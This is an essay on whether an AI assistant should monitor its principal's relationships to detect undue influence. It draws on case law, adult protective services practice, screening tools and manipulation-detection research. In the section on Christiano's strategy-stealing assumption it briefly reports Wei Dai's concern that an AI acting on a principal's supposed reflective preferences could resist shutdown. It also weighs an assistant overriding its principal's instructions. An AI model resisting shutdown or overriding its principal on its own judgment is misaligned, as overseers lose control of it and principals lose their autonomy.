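# Monitoring a principal's relationships to detect undue influence

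## Why an AI might watch whom its principal trusts

Undue influence is a legal term for persuasion so excessive that it replaces a person's will with another's and leads to an unfair result. Judges have long cancelled wills, gifts and contracts because of it. An AI assistant that moves money and answers messages faces the same problem before the transaction takes place, because the person it takes instructions from, its principal, may already be carrying out somebody else's wishes. One possible response is relationship monitoring, in which the assistant observes the principal's contacts, conversations and dependencies for signs that someone has gained power over the principal.

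Suppose a widow in her seventies has an AI assistant that pays her bills and keeps her calendar. In March she meets a new financial adviser, and by May he is in her calendar four days a week. In June she tells the assistant to transfer her savings to an account he manages, decline invitations from two friends of thirty years, and block their numbers. The instructions are lawful and clear, and she confirms them when the assistant asks whether she is sure. Under a policy of deference, what the principal now says settles what the assistant should do, so it would comply. That may be right, since the adviser may be competent and the friends tiresome. But he may also have spent three months telling her that the friends were after her money, and the assistant couldn't tell which from the instructions alone.

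### How undue influence differs from fraud, duress and incapacity

The doctrine of undue influence came out of the English courts. *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010), a study for the San Francisco Superior Court, reproduces the report of a will contest that Francis Bacon heard as Lord Chancellor in 1617. A woman had feigned affection for an old and weak man, turned him against his relatives and induced him to make a deed and a will in her favour. She then used threats and cruelty to stop him revoking them. Bacon voided both documents.

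Fleming (1966), writing for the California Court of Appeal in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, explains more fully what makes such influence a wrong of its own. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity that were dismissed the following month. By his account, he had gone forty hours without sleep when the district superintendent and the head of his school came to his apartment. He signed a resignation after they told him that they had his interests at heart, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that the district would fire him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once.

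Fleming found that this account did not support a claim of duress, fraud or mistake. Duress needs an unlawful act or threat, and the officials had threatened only proceedings that they had a right and a duty to begin. Fraud needs a knowing misrepresentation, which Odorizzi had not properly alleged. There was no mistake because both sides knew the material facts. That left undue influence, which is persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It requires a susceptible person and excessive pressure, and more of one makes up for less of the other.

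Incapacity is a more severe weakness than undue influence requires. Someone who lacks capacity cannot make a valid contract at all, whereas the weakness that undue influence exploits may come from age, pain or grief, and may be brief. People of sound mind can be unduly influenced too. Quinn and colleagues quote another California decision to the effect that overcoming a sound mind just takes more ingenuity. An assistant that caught every lie, flagged every unlawful threat and tested its principal's memory daily could therefore still miss what happened to Odorizzi.

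The line between undue influence and ordinary salesmanship is softer. A man who buys desert land in the hope of another Palm Springs has to live with the purchase, in Fleming's example, however glowing the seller's talk. Fleming offered seven signs of excess, several of which usually occur together:

- discussion at an unusual time
- signing in an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- heavy emphasis on the cost of delay
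- several persuaders against one person
- no independent adviser on the weaker side
- claims that there is no time to consult one

Most of these describe the conversation and who took part in it. None of them describes the terms of the deal.

Such conversations rarely have outside witnesses, so judges sometimes presume undue influence. In 2022 the Idaho Supreme Court adopted the rule for doing so from the Restatement (Third) of Property, an influential summary of US law, according to the American Law Institute's *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024). Under that rule, a court presumes undue influence once the challenger proves that there were suspicious circumstances around the transfer and a confidential relationship, in which one person relies on another's trust, care or authority. The recipient must then produce evidence to the contrary, but the challenger still has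 to persuade the court in the end, according to Mondaq's *Issues in Trust Estate Litigation Undue Influence Claims on the Rise*.

California goes further. In *Rice v. Clark* (Werdegar, 2002), the state's Supreme Court said that the burden of proof itself moves to the recipient on a showing of a confidential relationship, active participation in getting the document prepared or signed, and an undue benefit. Under *Probate Code section 21380* (Public.Law), certain classes of recipient must disprove undue influence by clear and convincing evidence. Gifts between living people can attract even more suspicion. The National Law Review describes a rule under which a confidential relationship alone raises the presumption of undue influence, on the reasoning that people seldom give away what they can still enjoy.

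These legal rules require someone to bear the burden of proof, and a judge can wait for the recipient to explain. The widow's assistant has no way to summon the adviser, and if it questions the widow, she may only repeat the adviser's explanation.

### California's four factors

California's current definition of undue influence took effect in January 2014. Before that, its courts used a definition from 1872, which still governs contract disputes (Quinn and Heisler, 2019, *Undue Influence*, slide presentation). Section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overrides a person's free will, causes them to act or refrain from acting, and has an inequitable result (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* applies the same definition in probate law, supplementing the older case law.

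A court has to consider four factors. The first is the victim's vulnerability, which includes illness, impaired cognition, emotional distress, isolation and dependency, and whether the influencer (the person under suspicion, guilty or not) knew or should have known of it. The second is the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a fiduciary, relative, carer, health or legal professional, spiritual adviser or expert. The third is the influencer's tactics, which include controlling the victim's medication, sleep, information or dealings with other people, using affection or intimidation, and changing property rights hastily or secretly. The fourth is the equity of the result, which concerns what the victim lost, how far the change departs from the victim's earlier intentions, and whether the value handed over fits the services received and the length and nature of the relationship.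 Adult protective services (APS), the US public agencies that investigate abuse of older adults and adults with disabilities, have a screening tool built on these factors.

Under the section's final provision, an inequitable result alone is not enough to prove undue influence. An assistant whose only evidence was the transaction could therefore never show that the legal definition was met, however unfair the transaction looked. The widow's bank records would show the amount, the payee and the break with decades of cautious saving, which bear mainly on the equity of the result. They would not show facts about the relationship, such as whether she has come to depend on the adviser, what he claims to be, or which of them first thought of blocking the friends.

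### Judging before the harm

Quinn and colleagues observe that court cases on undue influence usually concern a single past transaction, while social workers, doctors and hospital staff encounter it as an ongoing process, sometimes before any money has moved. They also report a concern about whether anyone can predict undue influence accurately enough to prevent it. Like a social worker, an AI assistant may encounter undue influence while it is happening, but the assistant can't visit the person at home.

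The facts of *Rice v. Clark*, as Werdegar sets them out, illustrate the gap. Cecilia Clare was 76 and childless when her husband died in 1988. Richard Clark came to repair her garage door, and over the next seven years he took over the upkeep of her properties, helped with her bills and acquired a key to her safe deposit box. From December 1994 she gave him $250 to $350 a day in cash. Her 1992 will had left him and his wife a farm and household property, and the rest to a local college for a school of music. In June 1995 she walked out of a lawyer's office without signing a new will. Over breakfast, Clark told her that any other lawyer would charge her again for the same papers. She returned about an hour after walking out and signed documents leaving everything to the Clarks, including real estate worth more than $4.5 million.

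The judges who later reviewed the case could compare the two wills, draw on what Clare's lawyers remembered of her, and see who ended up with the property. An assistant running her calendar that morning would have known only that she had just refused to sign and that a man had gone after her, and it would have had an hour to act.

The college sued and lost. The court found that Clare had no close family or other friends, so Clark, her longtime employee and friend, was a natural person to inherit. (A tenant brought the later Supreme Court case, which was decided on a narrower question about who had caused the documents to be written out.) Whether or not the first court was right, the evidence that cleared Clark was about the relationship. Without their seven-year relationship and the absence of anyone closer, the case would just be one of a handyman who received an estate. Information about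 relationships can help clear people as well as accuse them, which is perhaps the best argument for letting an assistant have it.

Undue influence is hard to establish even in hindsight. *The New Undue Influence*, from the ACTEC Foundation, presents research by law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord, who went through 6,817 California probate and trust matters and found 175 undue influence cases. Of those, 121 settled. Nine reached a verdict, eight of them without a jury, and the alleged wrongdoer won every time. Because so many cases settled, the nine verdicts are weak evidence of how many of the accused were guilty. But Weisbord plausibly explains the difficulty by pointing out that, where the law does not presume a confidential relationship, challengers have to reconstruct a long relationship between two people, usually after one of them has died.

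The Law Commission for England and Wales also concluded that undue influence is too hard to prove in will cases, according to Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*. Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft bill would let judges infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, and would require them to consider factors including "any relationship of influence". An assistant that keeps and reads its principal's messages has an advantage over all these courts, because she is alive and it may have years of messages to draw on.

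Banks in the United Kingdom also have to act beforehand, with much less information. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) concerned a woman whose new partner had persuaded her to exchange her mortgage-free home and savings for a property he was building. In 2013 he remortgaged it for £384,000. As far as the bank knew, £39,500 of that would clear his car loan and credit card. The court held that this was enough, on the face of the transaction, to put the bank on inquiry, which meant it had to take a fixed series of steps to make sure she understood the risk. It rejected a test of fact and degree, partly because the level of risk varies without limit and is not for the lender to judge.

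Under a rule like this, the bank doesn't have to study the couple's relationship. But the rule covers only when to warn someone. The widow's assistant faces the larger question of whether she is acting of her own free will, and an order to stop answering two old friends has no financial terms to inspect.

### When someone changes what the principal wants

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers whether people with AI systems on their side could compete with an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not theirs. The assumption, whose name comes from game theory, is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an equivalent strategy that yields a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they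 want in the long run.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If each group is as effective as the AI at acquiring influence, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people as a whole should end up with 99% of the total. This argument is easiest to apply to money, because an aligned AI can copy an unaligned one's investments exactly and pay the profits into a different account.

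Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and the fifth is the widow's problem. If an AI defines its goals as "whatever Paul wants", an opponent can leave Paul and his property unharmed and change what Paul wants. The AI then keeps protecting and growing his resources, but spends them as the altered Paul directs. The sixth failure occurs if some values are easier to talk people into than others, because people who hold the harder ones cannot copy persuasion as a strategy. The defence he mentions is to stop talking with people except in tightly controlled settings, which he suspects many would refuse to do.

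Christiano was writing about the long-run future of civilisation, and he thought the assumption was close enough to true to act on. Applying his fifth failure to one household is a small extrapolation, because the failure requires only an agent loyal to somebody's stated wishes and a third party with access to that person.

The third party can also be an institution or another AI. In Odorizzi's case it was a school district, acting through two officials. Christiano lists institutions that further their own agendas separately, though he judged them considerably weaker than people for the time being. Another AI could persuade the principal on the adviser's behalf or on no one's. An assistant that looked only for new names in the widow's calendar would miss a chatbot she talks to every evening.

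In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that this kind of loyalty is a handicap. Dai argued that users make many mistakes about how to reach their goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes out of corrigibility, a readiness to accept human correction, will do much worse than one that understands what the user is really after, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that the preference he meant the AI to serve is more like "make money and keep me in control of the company and its profits" than "start a car company". He later added that "in control" has to mean what the user would, on reflection, take it to mean, because the user may be unable to tell whether they are in control.

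That reply gives the assistant a reason to question the widow's instruction, since she would almost certainly want, on reflection, to stay in control of her savings, and the transfer may end that. But it doesn't give the assistant a way to find out whether she has already lost control. Wei Dai also warned that an AI acting on its estimate of someone's reflective preferences might decide that they would want it to keep running, and resist when the actual person tries to switch it off. Christiano allowed that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, for robustness, even where reflection would favour something else. An assistant built on that principle could question the transfer, but would let it go ahead if the widow insisted, whatever it had learned about the adviser.

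## How adult protective services investigate suspected undue influence

APS caseworkers already judge ongoing relationships like the widow's. Every US state runs an APS programme, but state laws differ on whom the programmes serve and what they investigate (Congressional Research Service, *Adult Protective Services*, 2026). California gives its investigators a four-hour course on undue influence. Most of the course follows one case, about a man called Sam and his friend Larry (Heisler, *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual*, 2023).

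Sam and Larry are based on a real prosecution, *People v. Brock*, whose facts Simons (2006) set out for the California Court of Appeal. Norman Roussey, the real Sam, had suffered from an anxiety disorder since childhood, and his mother managed the money and the shopping. When she fell ill, he hired a lawyer, and at the lawyer's office he met Ronald Brock, who had a law degree but was not a member of the bar. After her death, Brock drove Roussey around, helped him through anxiety attacks and travelled with him at Roussey's expense. Between 1997 and 2002, Roussey gave him more than $600,000. Roussey told an investigator, "I help [defendant and] he helps me".

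The training version leaves out several awkward facts, so it is worth reading the two side by side.

### From the report to the interview

An investigation begins when somebody reports a concern. In the training case, Sam's niece Karen makes the report. Sam had set up an annuity for her but cancelled it straight away because Larry told him he could not afford it. Karen knew her uncle had plenty of money. When she rang to ask, Larry answered and said Sam was too ill to talk.

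An intake worker asks who the alleged victim and perpetrator are, where the abuse happened and what kind it was, and decides whether the report meets the state's criteria. Some agencies accept only cases in which the accused has a trusted or continuing relationship with the client, according to the federal Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*. Those agencies leave certain phone scams and business frauds to the police and other authorities. If the worker accepts the report, a caseworker usually starts within a day, checks for emergencies and contacts the client.

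Investigators can struggle to reach the client without the suspected influencer interfering. In April 2002 a police officer, Carlton Brown, left a message on Roussey's phone, and Brock called back. He said that an interview would make Roussey too anxious, and that Roussey's brother was the one trying to take his money. When Diane Wilson, the APS caseworker, arrived, Roussey became upset and said he needed to call Brock. Brock told her he did not want her to talk to Roussey.

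When Brown and Wilson did meet Roussey, he talked slowly and seemed confused and fearful at times. Asked about his finances, he said they had better ask Brock, and that he didn't want to get into trouble. Wilson gave him a short test of mental function, and he scored in the normal range. She still concluded from their conversation that he had a cognitive impairment and depended on Brock emotionally. The training case unfortunately leaves out the normal score, the fact a trainee would most need to think about.

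### Working back to the start of the relationship

Heisler tells investigators to ask how the relationship has changed since it began, what caused the change, and whether anyone tried to separate the client from family or friends. Other questions help assess how much freedom the client has left, such as whether the client is afraid of the influencer and whether the client can make a decision that the influencer dislikes.

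Next comes a baseline. The investigator finds out how the client made important decisions before the influencer arrived, including:

- how much the client gave away, and to whom
- whether the client banked online, by post or in person
- whom the client consulted about large purchases
- what the client wanted the money for, such as future care or a legacy

The investigator compares this with the decisions made since, asking who suggested each transaction, who gained from it, and whether it was rushed or kept secret. If a lawyer took part, the investigator asks who chose the lawyer, who drove the client to the meeting, and whether the lawyer and client had any time alone together. A visit to a new doctor shortly before the transaction raises similar questions. The investigator then puts the results on a timeline.

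In Roussey's case, a timeline would have shown him putting money away and Brock getting it out again. Roussey bought a $100,000 annuity in 1998, and Brock rang the bank, claimed to be his legal adviser and had it cancelled. In June 2000 Roussey mortgaged his house for $350,000 at Brock's request and gave Brock half. In January 2002 Roussey bought another annuity, with his niece as beneficiary. Brock persuaded him to cancel it and took a cancellation letter to the bank. The bank's financial adviser insisted on seeing Roussey in person, so Roussey went in and cancelled it himself.

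The bank's precaution achieved nothing because it confirmed only that the instruction came from Roussey. The timeline is also limited, because it shows the order of events but not whose idea they were. Roussey first testified that Brock had told him to sign the letter, but under cross-examination he said that cancelling had been his own idea and that Brock had only helped.

### What counts as consent

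Influencers usually defend themselves by saying that the client agreed. Heisler gives three elements of valid consent, all of which must exist at the time the person agrees:

1. The person has the ability to make this particular decision. Ability varies with the importance and complexity of the choice, and illness or medication can affect it.
2. The person understands the true nature of the transaction. Nobody has deceived them, and they have had a chance to talk it over with others, whether or not they took it.
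3. The person acts freely and voluntarily. A threat to abandon them, keep their grandchildren away or put them in a nursing home can defeat consent as surely as a threat of violence.

Heisler warns investigators that asking the client "Did you agree to this?" is not enough. A client may not realise that somebody has deceived them, or may love the influencer and want to protect them. The widow's assistant asked her much the same question when it asked whether she was sure. It would have done better to ask what she expected to happen to her savings, who had explained the transfer to her, and what she thought would happen if she refused.

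Customs around consent also vary between families. Some clients leave decisions to an eldest child or a community leader, or come from a tradition of sharing money. Heisler advises investigators to ask such clients how they make decisions and whether someone else normally makes this kind of decision for them. An investigator who doesn't ask could easily mistake these customs for undue influence.

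Heisler reminds trainees that adults may make decisions that others disapprove of and that go against their own interests, provided that they have decision-making ability and nobody has tricked or unduly influenced them. She also tells trainees to judge the fairness of a result from the client's point of view. An investigator therefore can't base a finding only on the foolishness of a gift, but still has to establish whether the giver was unduly influenced, because the right to make such a decision depends on the answer.

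### Why the court reversed Brock's conviction

Brock's case also depended on consent. Taking property is not theft by larceny if the owner consents, and Roussey had signed the cheques. The trial judge gave the jury the standard instruction on consent, with the same three elements that Heisler teaches, and added that jurors could find that Roussey had not consented if Brock had exerted undue influence over him. The judge used the old Civil Code definition of undue influence, which includes taking unfair advantage of another's "weakness of mind". The jury convicted Brock of theft from an elder and grand theft. The court sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to repay $661,400.

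The Court of Appeal reversed both convictions. Simons wrote that the instructions were "far too inclusive" and that undue influence, as they defined it, was little more than overpersuasion. Under them, a jury could convict whenever a transaction favored the defendant so heavily that the other person must have been unreasonable to agree to it.

Simons observed that the trial judge's instructions turned hard bargaining into theft, and the prosecution's own evidence illustrated this. When Brock lost his job at the law office, he demanded severance pay, and his employer eventually paid him $130,000. Prosecutors offered this payment as an earlier example of elder abuse, even though the employer was an experienced lawyer and the lawyer representing him in the negotiations had advised him that he owed nothing.

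The jury could lawfully have convicted Brock for obtaining consent by duress or misrepresentation. But the prosecutor had conceded more than once that her case was about undue influence, so the court could not assume that the jurors had relied on anything else. Prosecutors did not retry him, according to Quinn and Heisler.

The ruling rests on the breadth of the Civil Code definition, though people who train investigators tend to describe it as a ruling about vagueness. Heisler says the court found the definition too vague to warn offenders what was criminal, and Quinn and Heisler call it both vague and overbroad. The difference matters to anyone writing a rule for an assistant, because more precise wording can fix a vague rule but won't stop an overly broad one from catching lawful conduct. Heisler believes that California's 2014 definition has solved the problem, but by 2019 no prosecutor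 in the state had relied on it in a criminal case.

### The screening tool

Caseworkers can organise their evidence with the *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016), a form by Quinn, Nerenberg, Navarro and Wilber. It has one page for each of the four factors in California's definition. Caseworkers tick warning signs in the left column and write down examples, documents and quotations in the right. A selection of the items, with matching evidence from Brock's case, illustrates how the form works.

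| Factor | Some of the warning signs | Evidence about Roussey and Brock |
|---|---|---|
| Client's vulnerability | Poor health, memory problems, grief or anxiety, isolation, dependence on others, influencer's knowledge of the weakness | Lifelong anxiety disorder, mother's death, Brock's help during anxiety attacks |
| Influencer's authority or power | Family tie, caring role, professional standing, power of attorney, control of the client's money, access to the home or private information | Law degree, job with Roussey's lawyer, claim to be his legal adviser |
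| Actions or tactics | Control of food, sleep or medication, isolation from visitors or mail, replacement of the usual doctor or lawyer, repeated requests, haste and secrecy | Frequent requests for money, instructions to keep payments quiet, pursuit of Roussey around the house until he signed |
| Unfair or improper outcome | Financial loss, new beneficiaries or signatories, gifts out of proportion to the relationship, loss of a home, depression | More than $600,000 in payments, the niece's cancelled annuity, fines for tax returns that Brock had claimed to prepare |

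The form has no score or threshold. At the end, the caseworker ticks whichever of four summary statements she believes, such as that the client appears to be vulnerable. The next step depends on her supervisor and the agency's policy. She might refer the client for a capacity assessment, interview the neighbours, or ask the client's bank for information or monitoring.

The CUIST therefore contains no formula that an engineer could automate. Software could read the record of a new signatory on an account, but a caseworker usually has to meet someone to see that they are afraid. Some warning signs, such as control of access to information, could also describe the assistant itself.

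There is also no good evidence that the tool works. Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it using four focus groups of APS providers (33 people in all), a pilot by 15 APS staff, and interviews with four elder abuse experts and two APS administrators. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what experienced people look for, but they do not establish how often a completed form is right or whether two caseworkers would fill it in the same way. The researchers left both questions to later work. In 2023 Heisler was still telling trainees that nobody had validated the CUIST and that courts would probably not admit it as evidence.

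There is no gold standard among screening tools for elder mistreatment in general, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Elder Mistreatment Detection and Screening Instruments*.

Two short cases from Quinn and Heisler's slides show how much can remain uncertain after the checklist is filled in. Mr. L., who is 81 and near death in hospital, has made a new will leaving everything to his caregiver of two years. His only relative, a niece in another state, is certain the caregiver influenced him. Mrs. C., who is 75, gave her neighbours $14,000 to buy a boat shortly after her husband died. By all accounts, she had never been generous or liked boats.

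Mr. L. would meet many of the items on a checklist, because he is ill, depends on others for daily care and has changed his estate plans in favour of a caregiver. Yet his mind is sound and the caregiver is his only social support, so the will may be natural. Mrs. C. has fewer obvious weaknesses, and her neighbours have no evident authority over her, but her gift looks odder. Quinn and Heisler leave both cases as questions for discussion. To assess them further, a caseworker would need to know who first mentioned the will or the boat, and what they said.

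### A finding that the client may reject

At the end of the investigation, the caseworker decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. Two-thirds of APS programmes require a preponderance of the evidence, usually defined as the greater weight of the evidence, according to the Administration for Community Living. Others use a lower standard, such as probable cause, or the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. Six states have no defined standard.

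California's trainers have given conflicting advice on whether a finding of undue influence requires all four factors. Heisler says in the 2023 manual that all four must be established. In 2019 Quinn and Heisler told APS staff that a judge must consider all four but can find undue influence even if some are absent. The statute supports the 2019 version, because it requires only that a court consider the factors. The difference may be small in practice, because the definition requires excessive persuasion and an inequitable result. A court therefore seems to need evidence of tactics and outcome either way, though it could perhaps find undue influence without vulnerability and apparent authority.

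The manual's stricter rule still has some merit, because an APS finding comes from a caseworker rather than a judge who has heard both sides. The rule matters most when the client disagrees. Heisler tells investigators that they can confirm an allegation even if the client denies having been influenced, as long as they have evidence for each factor. Investigators can learn little from a denial, since someone under an influencer's control and someone acting freely would both be likely to deny it. Counting the denial as a further symptom would be unfair, because then nothing the client said could clear the accused. Heisler's requirement of separate evidence for each factor gives some protection against that.

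Clients can also refuse services after the finding, unless a court decides that they cannot make sound decisions about their own health and safety, according to the Congressional Research Service. The caseworker may offer counselling, help with debt, a support group, or a lawyer who can revoke a power of attorney. Heisler lists guardianship, in which a court puts someone else in charge of the client's affairs, as the last resort. APS may therefore have to leave a client alone even when it disbelieves them, which makes a mistaken finding less damaging.

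Roussey was given less freedom than that. In the month Brown first rang him, Wilson had his bank accounts frozen and recommended a conservatorship, California's form of guardianship for adults, and the police searched his home with a warrant. Expert witnesses later disagreed about his mental state. A psychologist and a psychiatrist called by the prosecution found him impaired and vulnerable to undue influence. A psychologist for the defence concluded that he had faked his poor test results, functioned independently and was no easier to influence than anyone else. The prosecution's experts firmly rejected that view, and the training case includes only their conclusions. If the defence expert was right, the authorities had taken away a capable man's access to his own money.

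The freeze did not stop the payments either. Two months later, in June 2002, Roussey withdrew $119,558 from another annuity at Brock's request and split the money with him.

### The national figures

The latest national data, from the National Adult Maltreatment Reporting System, cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. All 56 state and territorial programmes contribute to the system, but some measures cover fewer of them.

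| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,531,766 |
| Reports accepted for investigation | 885,267 (57.8%) |
| Clients investigated | 876,236 |
| Clients with at least one substantiated allegation | 303,338 (34.6%) |
| Financial exploitation allegations substantiated | 15.2% |
| Financial exploitation allegations unsubstantiated | 59.1% |
| Median length of an investigation | 36 days |
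| Clients' cases closed by the client's decision | 6.3% |

The system has no category for undue influence, and the overall substantiation rate is a poor guide to it. About two-thirds of the people with substantiated allegations were neglecting themselves, for example by going without food or medical care, which needs no perpetrator. Financial exploitation is much closer to undue influence, and caseworkers substantiated fewer than one in six of those allegations. An unsubstantiated allegation may be true but lack evidence, so these figures don't measure how often reporters are wrong. They do show that investigations seldom confirm a suspicion, even after an intake worker has screened the report.

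Refusals are also hard to interpret, because the 6.3% of cases closed by the client's decision (6.5% among those with a substantiated allegation) can include both people who turned down services and people who would not let the investigation finish. Quinn and Heisler say that people under undue influence often side with the influencer, so a higher share of their cases may close this way.

Self-neglect is the concern that comes back to APS most often, according to NCEA's *Elder Self-Neglect* (2025). This finding doesn't show how often an influencer returns after a case closes. The reasons for closure don't show whether the intervention helped or did harm, because a case can close with services complete and the client worse off.

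### What continuous monitoring would lack

APS investigates only after receiving a report. The report gives the investigator a specific allegation to test, and intake workers turn away about 42% of reports before anyone questions the client. An assistant that constantly monitors its principal's relationships starts without a report, so it examines everyone the principal knows, including people nobody has ever suspected.

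A serious weakness of reports, though, is that they depend on somebody noticing. Professionals made 57.4% of the reports behind investigations in 2023, relatives made 13.6%, and the person concerned made fewer than 5%. Karen noticed because she kept ringing her uncle. An influencer who cuts off the person's last friend removes the last likely reporter, and the assistant might then be the only one left to see what was happening. That is a real argument for continuous monitoring, and it applies to the people most at risk.

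Investigations also have time limits, unlike continuous monitoring. State policies give investigators 30 to 90 days to finish, and then the case closes or moves on to services. An assistant that found nothing wrong with the adviser in May would still be examining him in June, and each further month would give it another chance to find something that looked suspicious.

The assistant would also hear from fewer people than a caseworker would. APS caseworkers can interview relatives, friends and service providers, though to protect the client's privacy they are supposed to do so only when the case requires it. They can also hear from the accused. Brock told Brown that Roussey was helping him through financial difficulty, and that he and his family would inherit the estate in return for his care. The widow's assistant hears only from her and from people who write to her. Once she has blocked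 her two old friends, it stops hearing from them, and contacting them would reveal her affairs to people she had chosen to shut out.

Finally, someone is accountable for an APS investigation. A named caseworker makes the finding, usually under a defined standard of evidence, and there is about one supervisor for every four hotline workers and investigators. Only a court can impose services. The first federal regulations for APS, which states must follow by May 2028, will also require policies on conflicts of interest. An assistant that quietly concluded the adviser was dangerous would have none of these safeguards unless its developer supplied them.

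Software could fairly easily require a trigger and follow a time limit. Hearing the adviser's side and holding someone accountable for a mistake would be harder, because both require people outside the conversation, who would have to learn a good deal about the widow's private life.

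## What an AI can observe about a relationship

The widow's assistant may hold records that a caseworker would have trouble getting, though it can't visit her at home. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes users who already connect AI systems to their calendars and grant them more permissions so the systems can work with less supervision. An assistant with access to the widow's inbox, phone, calendar and bank account would have a record of her friendship with the adviser from the day it began.

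### Matching warning signs to data

Some of these records show only who was in contact with whom, when and for how long. They would show the adviser's visits rising to four a week and the two old friends' calls going unanswered, but not why. Message text and recorded speech sometimes give the reason. But to find one sentence about the friends and her money, the assistant would have to read everything anyone wrote to her.

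The table lists ten signs of undue influence and the data an assistant would need to observe each one. The intrusiveness ratings are rough judgements of how much unrelated private information the data would expose.

| Sign | Data needed | Intrusiveness | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old friends and relatives drop out of the principal's life | Years of call, message and calendar records | Moderate | Deaths, house moves, a quarrel |
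| One new person takes up most of the principal's time | Calendar, call records, location | Moderate, or high with location | A new partner, or a carer after an operation |
| The new person starts nearly all the contact | Times and senders of calls and messages | Moderate | The principal dislikes the telephone |
| The principal changes lawyer, doctor or bank | Email, calendar, payments | Moderate | The old one retired |
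| Money goes to the new person | Bank and card records | Moderate | Wages, a loan, shared costs |
| Someone else answers for the principal | Device log-ins, writing style, voice | High | Help with failing eyesight |
| The new person attends meetings with doctors and lawyers | Calendar, email, both people's location | High | The principal needs a lift |
| The new person tracks the principal or checks their phone | Sharing settings, message text | High | A safety arrangement after a fall |
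| The new person presses for haste or secrecy | Message text, recorded calls, speech at home | Very high | A real deadline, a surprise party |
| The new person runs down friends and family | Message text, recorded calls, speech at home | Very high | The criticism is true |

One innocent event can explain several rows. If the widow broke her hip, she would see less of her friends, spend most days with a carer, pay the carer, and need the carer to go with her to the doctor. An assistant that counted these as four separate pieces of evidence would badly overstate the case against the carer.

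Changes in a person's life are usually more informative than its current state, because some people have always had few friends or left money matters to someone else. A long memory therefore helps an assistant, but only if its records begin before the relationship does. If the adviser had set up the assistant for the widow in April, it would have no records from before he entered her life.

### Learning from labelled conversations

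To build a detector that works from text, researchers collect conversations and ask people to label each one as manipulative or not. They then use the labels to train a model, or to test one that follows written instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an early dataset of this kind, *MentalManip*, from film scripts. They found candidate dialogues by searching for 175 phrases common in manipulative talk and by training a classifier. Three students labelled each one, and the finished set has 4,000 dialogues. The students agreed only moderately, scoring 0.596 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

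Early models often flagged dialogues as manipulative when they weren't. Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged and found that only 464 were manipulative. Dartmouth, the researchers' university, reported that models, especially smaller ones, tended to mistake rudeness and swearing for manipulation. A model that makes this mistake would probably fail to flag the widow's adviser, who has every reason to be charming.

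*Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) tested GPT-4o on the dialogues where all three labellers had agreed. GPT-4o was right 77.8% of the time when it was given a few examples and told to reason step by step. Always answering "manipulative" would have scored about 69%, because that share of the dialogues was manipulative. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 73.9%, and its other results imply that it wrongly flagged roughly seven in ten of the innocent dialogues.

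Film dialogue is also a poor guide to how people talk. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses dialogues from unscripted web videos instead. Twelve trained annotators labelled 9,401 of them, and the study kept the 5,000 with the best labels. Its training method improved accuracy by 14.0% over the strongest alternative tested, although discarding doubtful labels may have removed some of the hardest cases. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) adds 220 conversations among several people from reality shows. These are closer to the Odorizzi case, in which two officials pressured one man.

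Gao and colleagues also found that a language model could explain why a dialogue was manipulative by citing a backhanded compliment or a loaded question, but could explain why one was innocent only by listing the tactics that were missing. Similarly, a threat in the adviser's messages would be strong evidence against him, but no ordinary message could be equally strong evidence in his favor.

A perfect score on these datasets would not show that a system can detect undue influence. Both MentalManip and the web-video dataset define manipulation as using language to influence someone's state of mind for the speaker's benefit. A flattering salesman can meet that definition without exerting undue influence. The labellers also judged short extracts of dialogue between "Person1" and "Person2", so they knew little about the relationship and nothing about what the listener eventually gave up.

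### Memory across conversations

A remark such as "I'm just worried about you" can be support or control, depending on what came before, as Kandala, Manchanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *EchoGuard*. People who judge one incident at a time can miss the pattern too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a Home Office analysis of UK domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

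Peart and colleagues tested whether AI assistants can connect remarks scattered through a conversation. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user sends 21 messages asking for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and makes five worrying remarks. The remarks come either together in the last message or one at a time, every fifth message. Two of the support workers set the standard for a good reply, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

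| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

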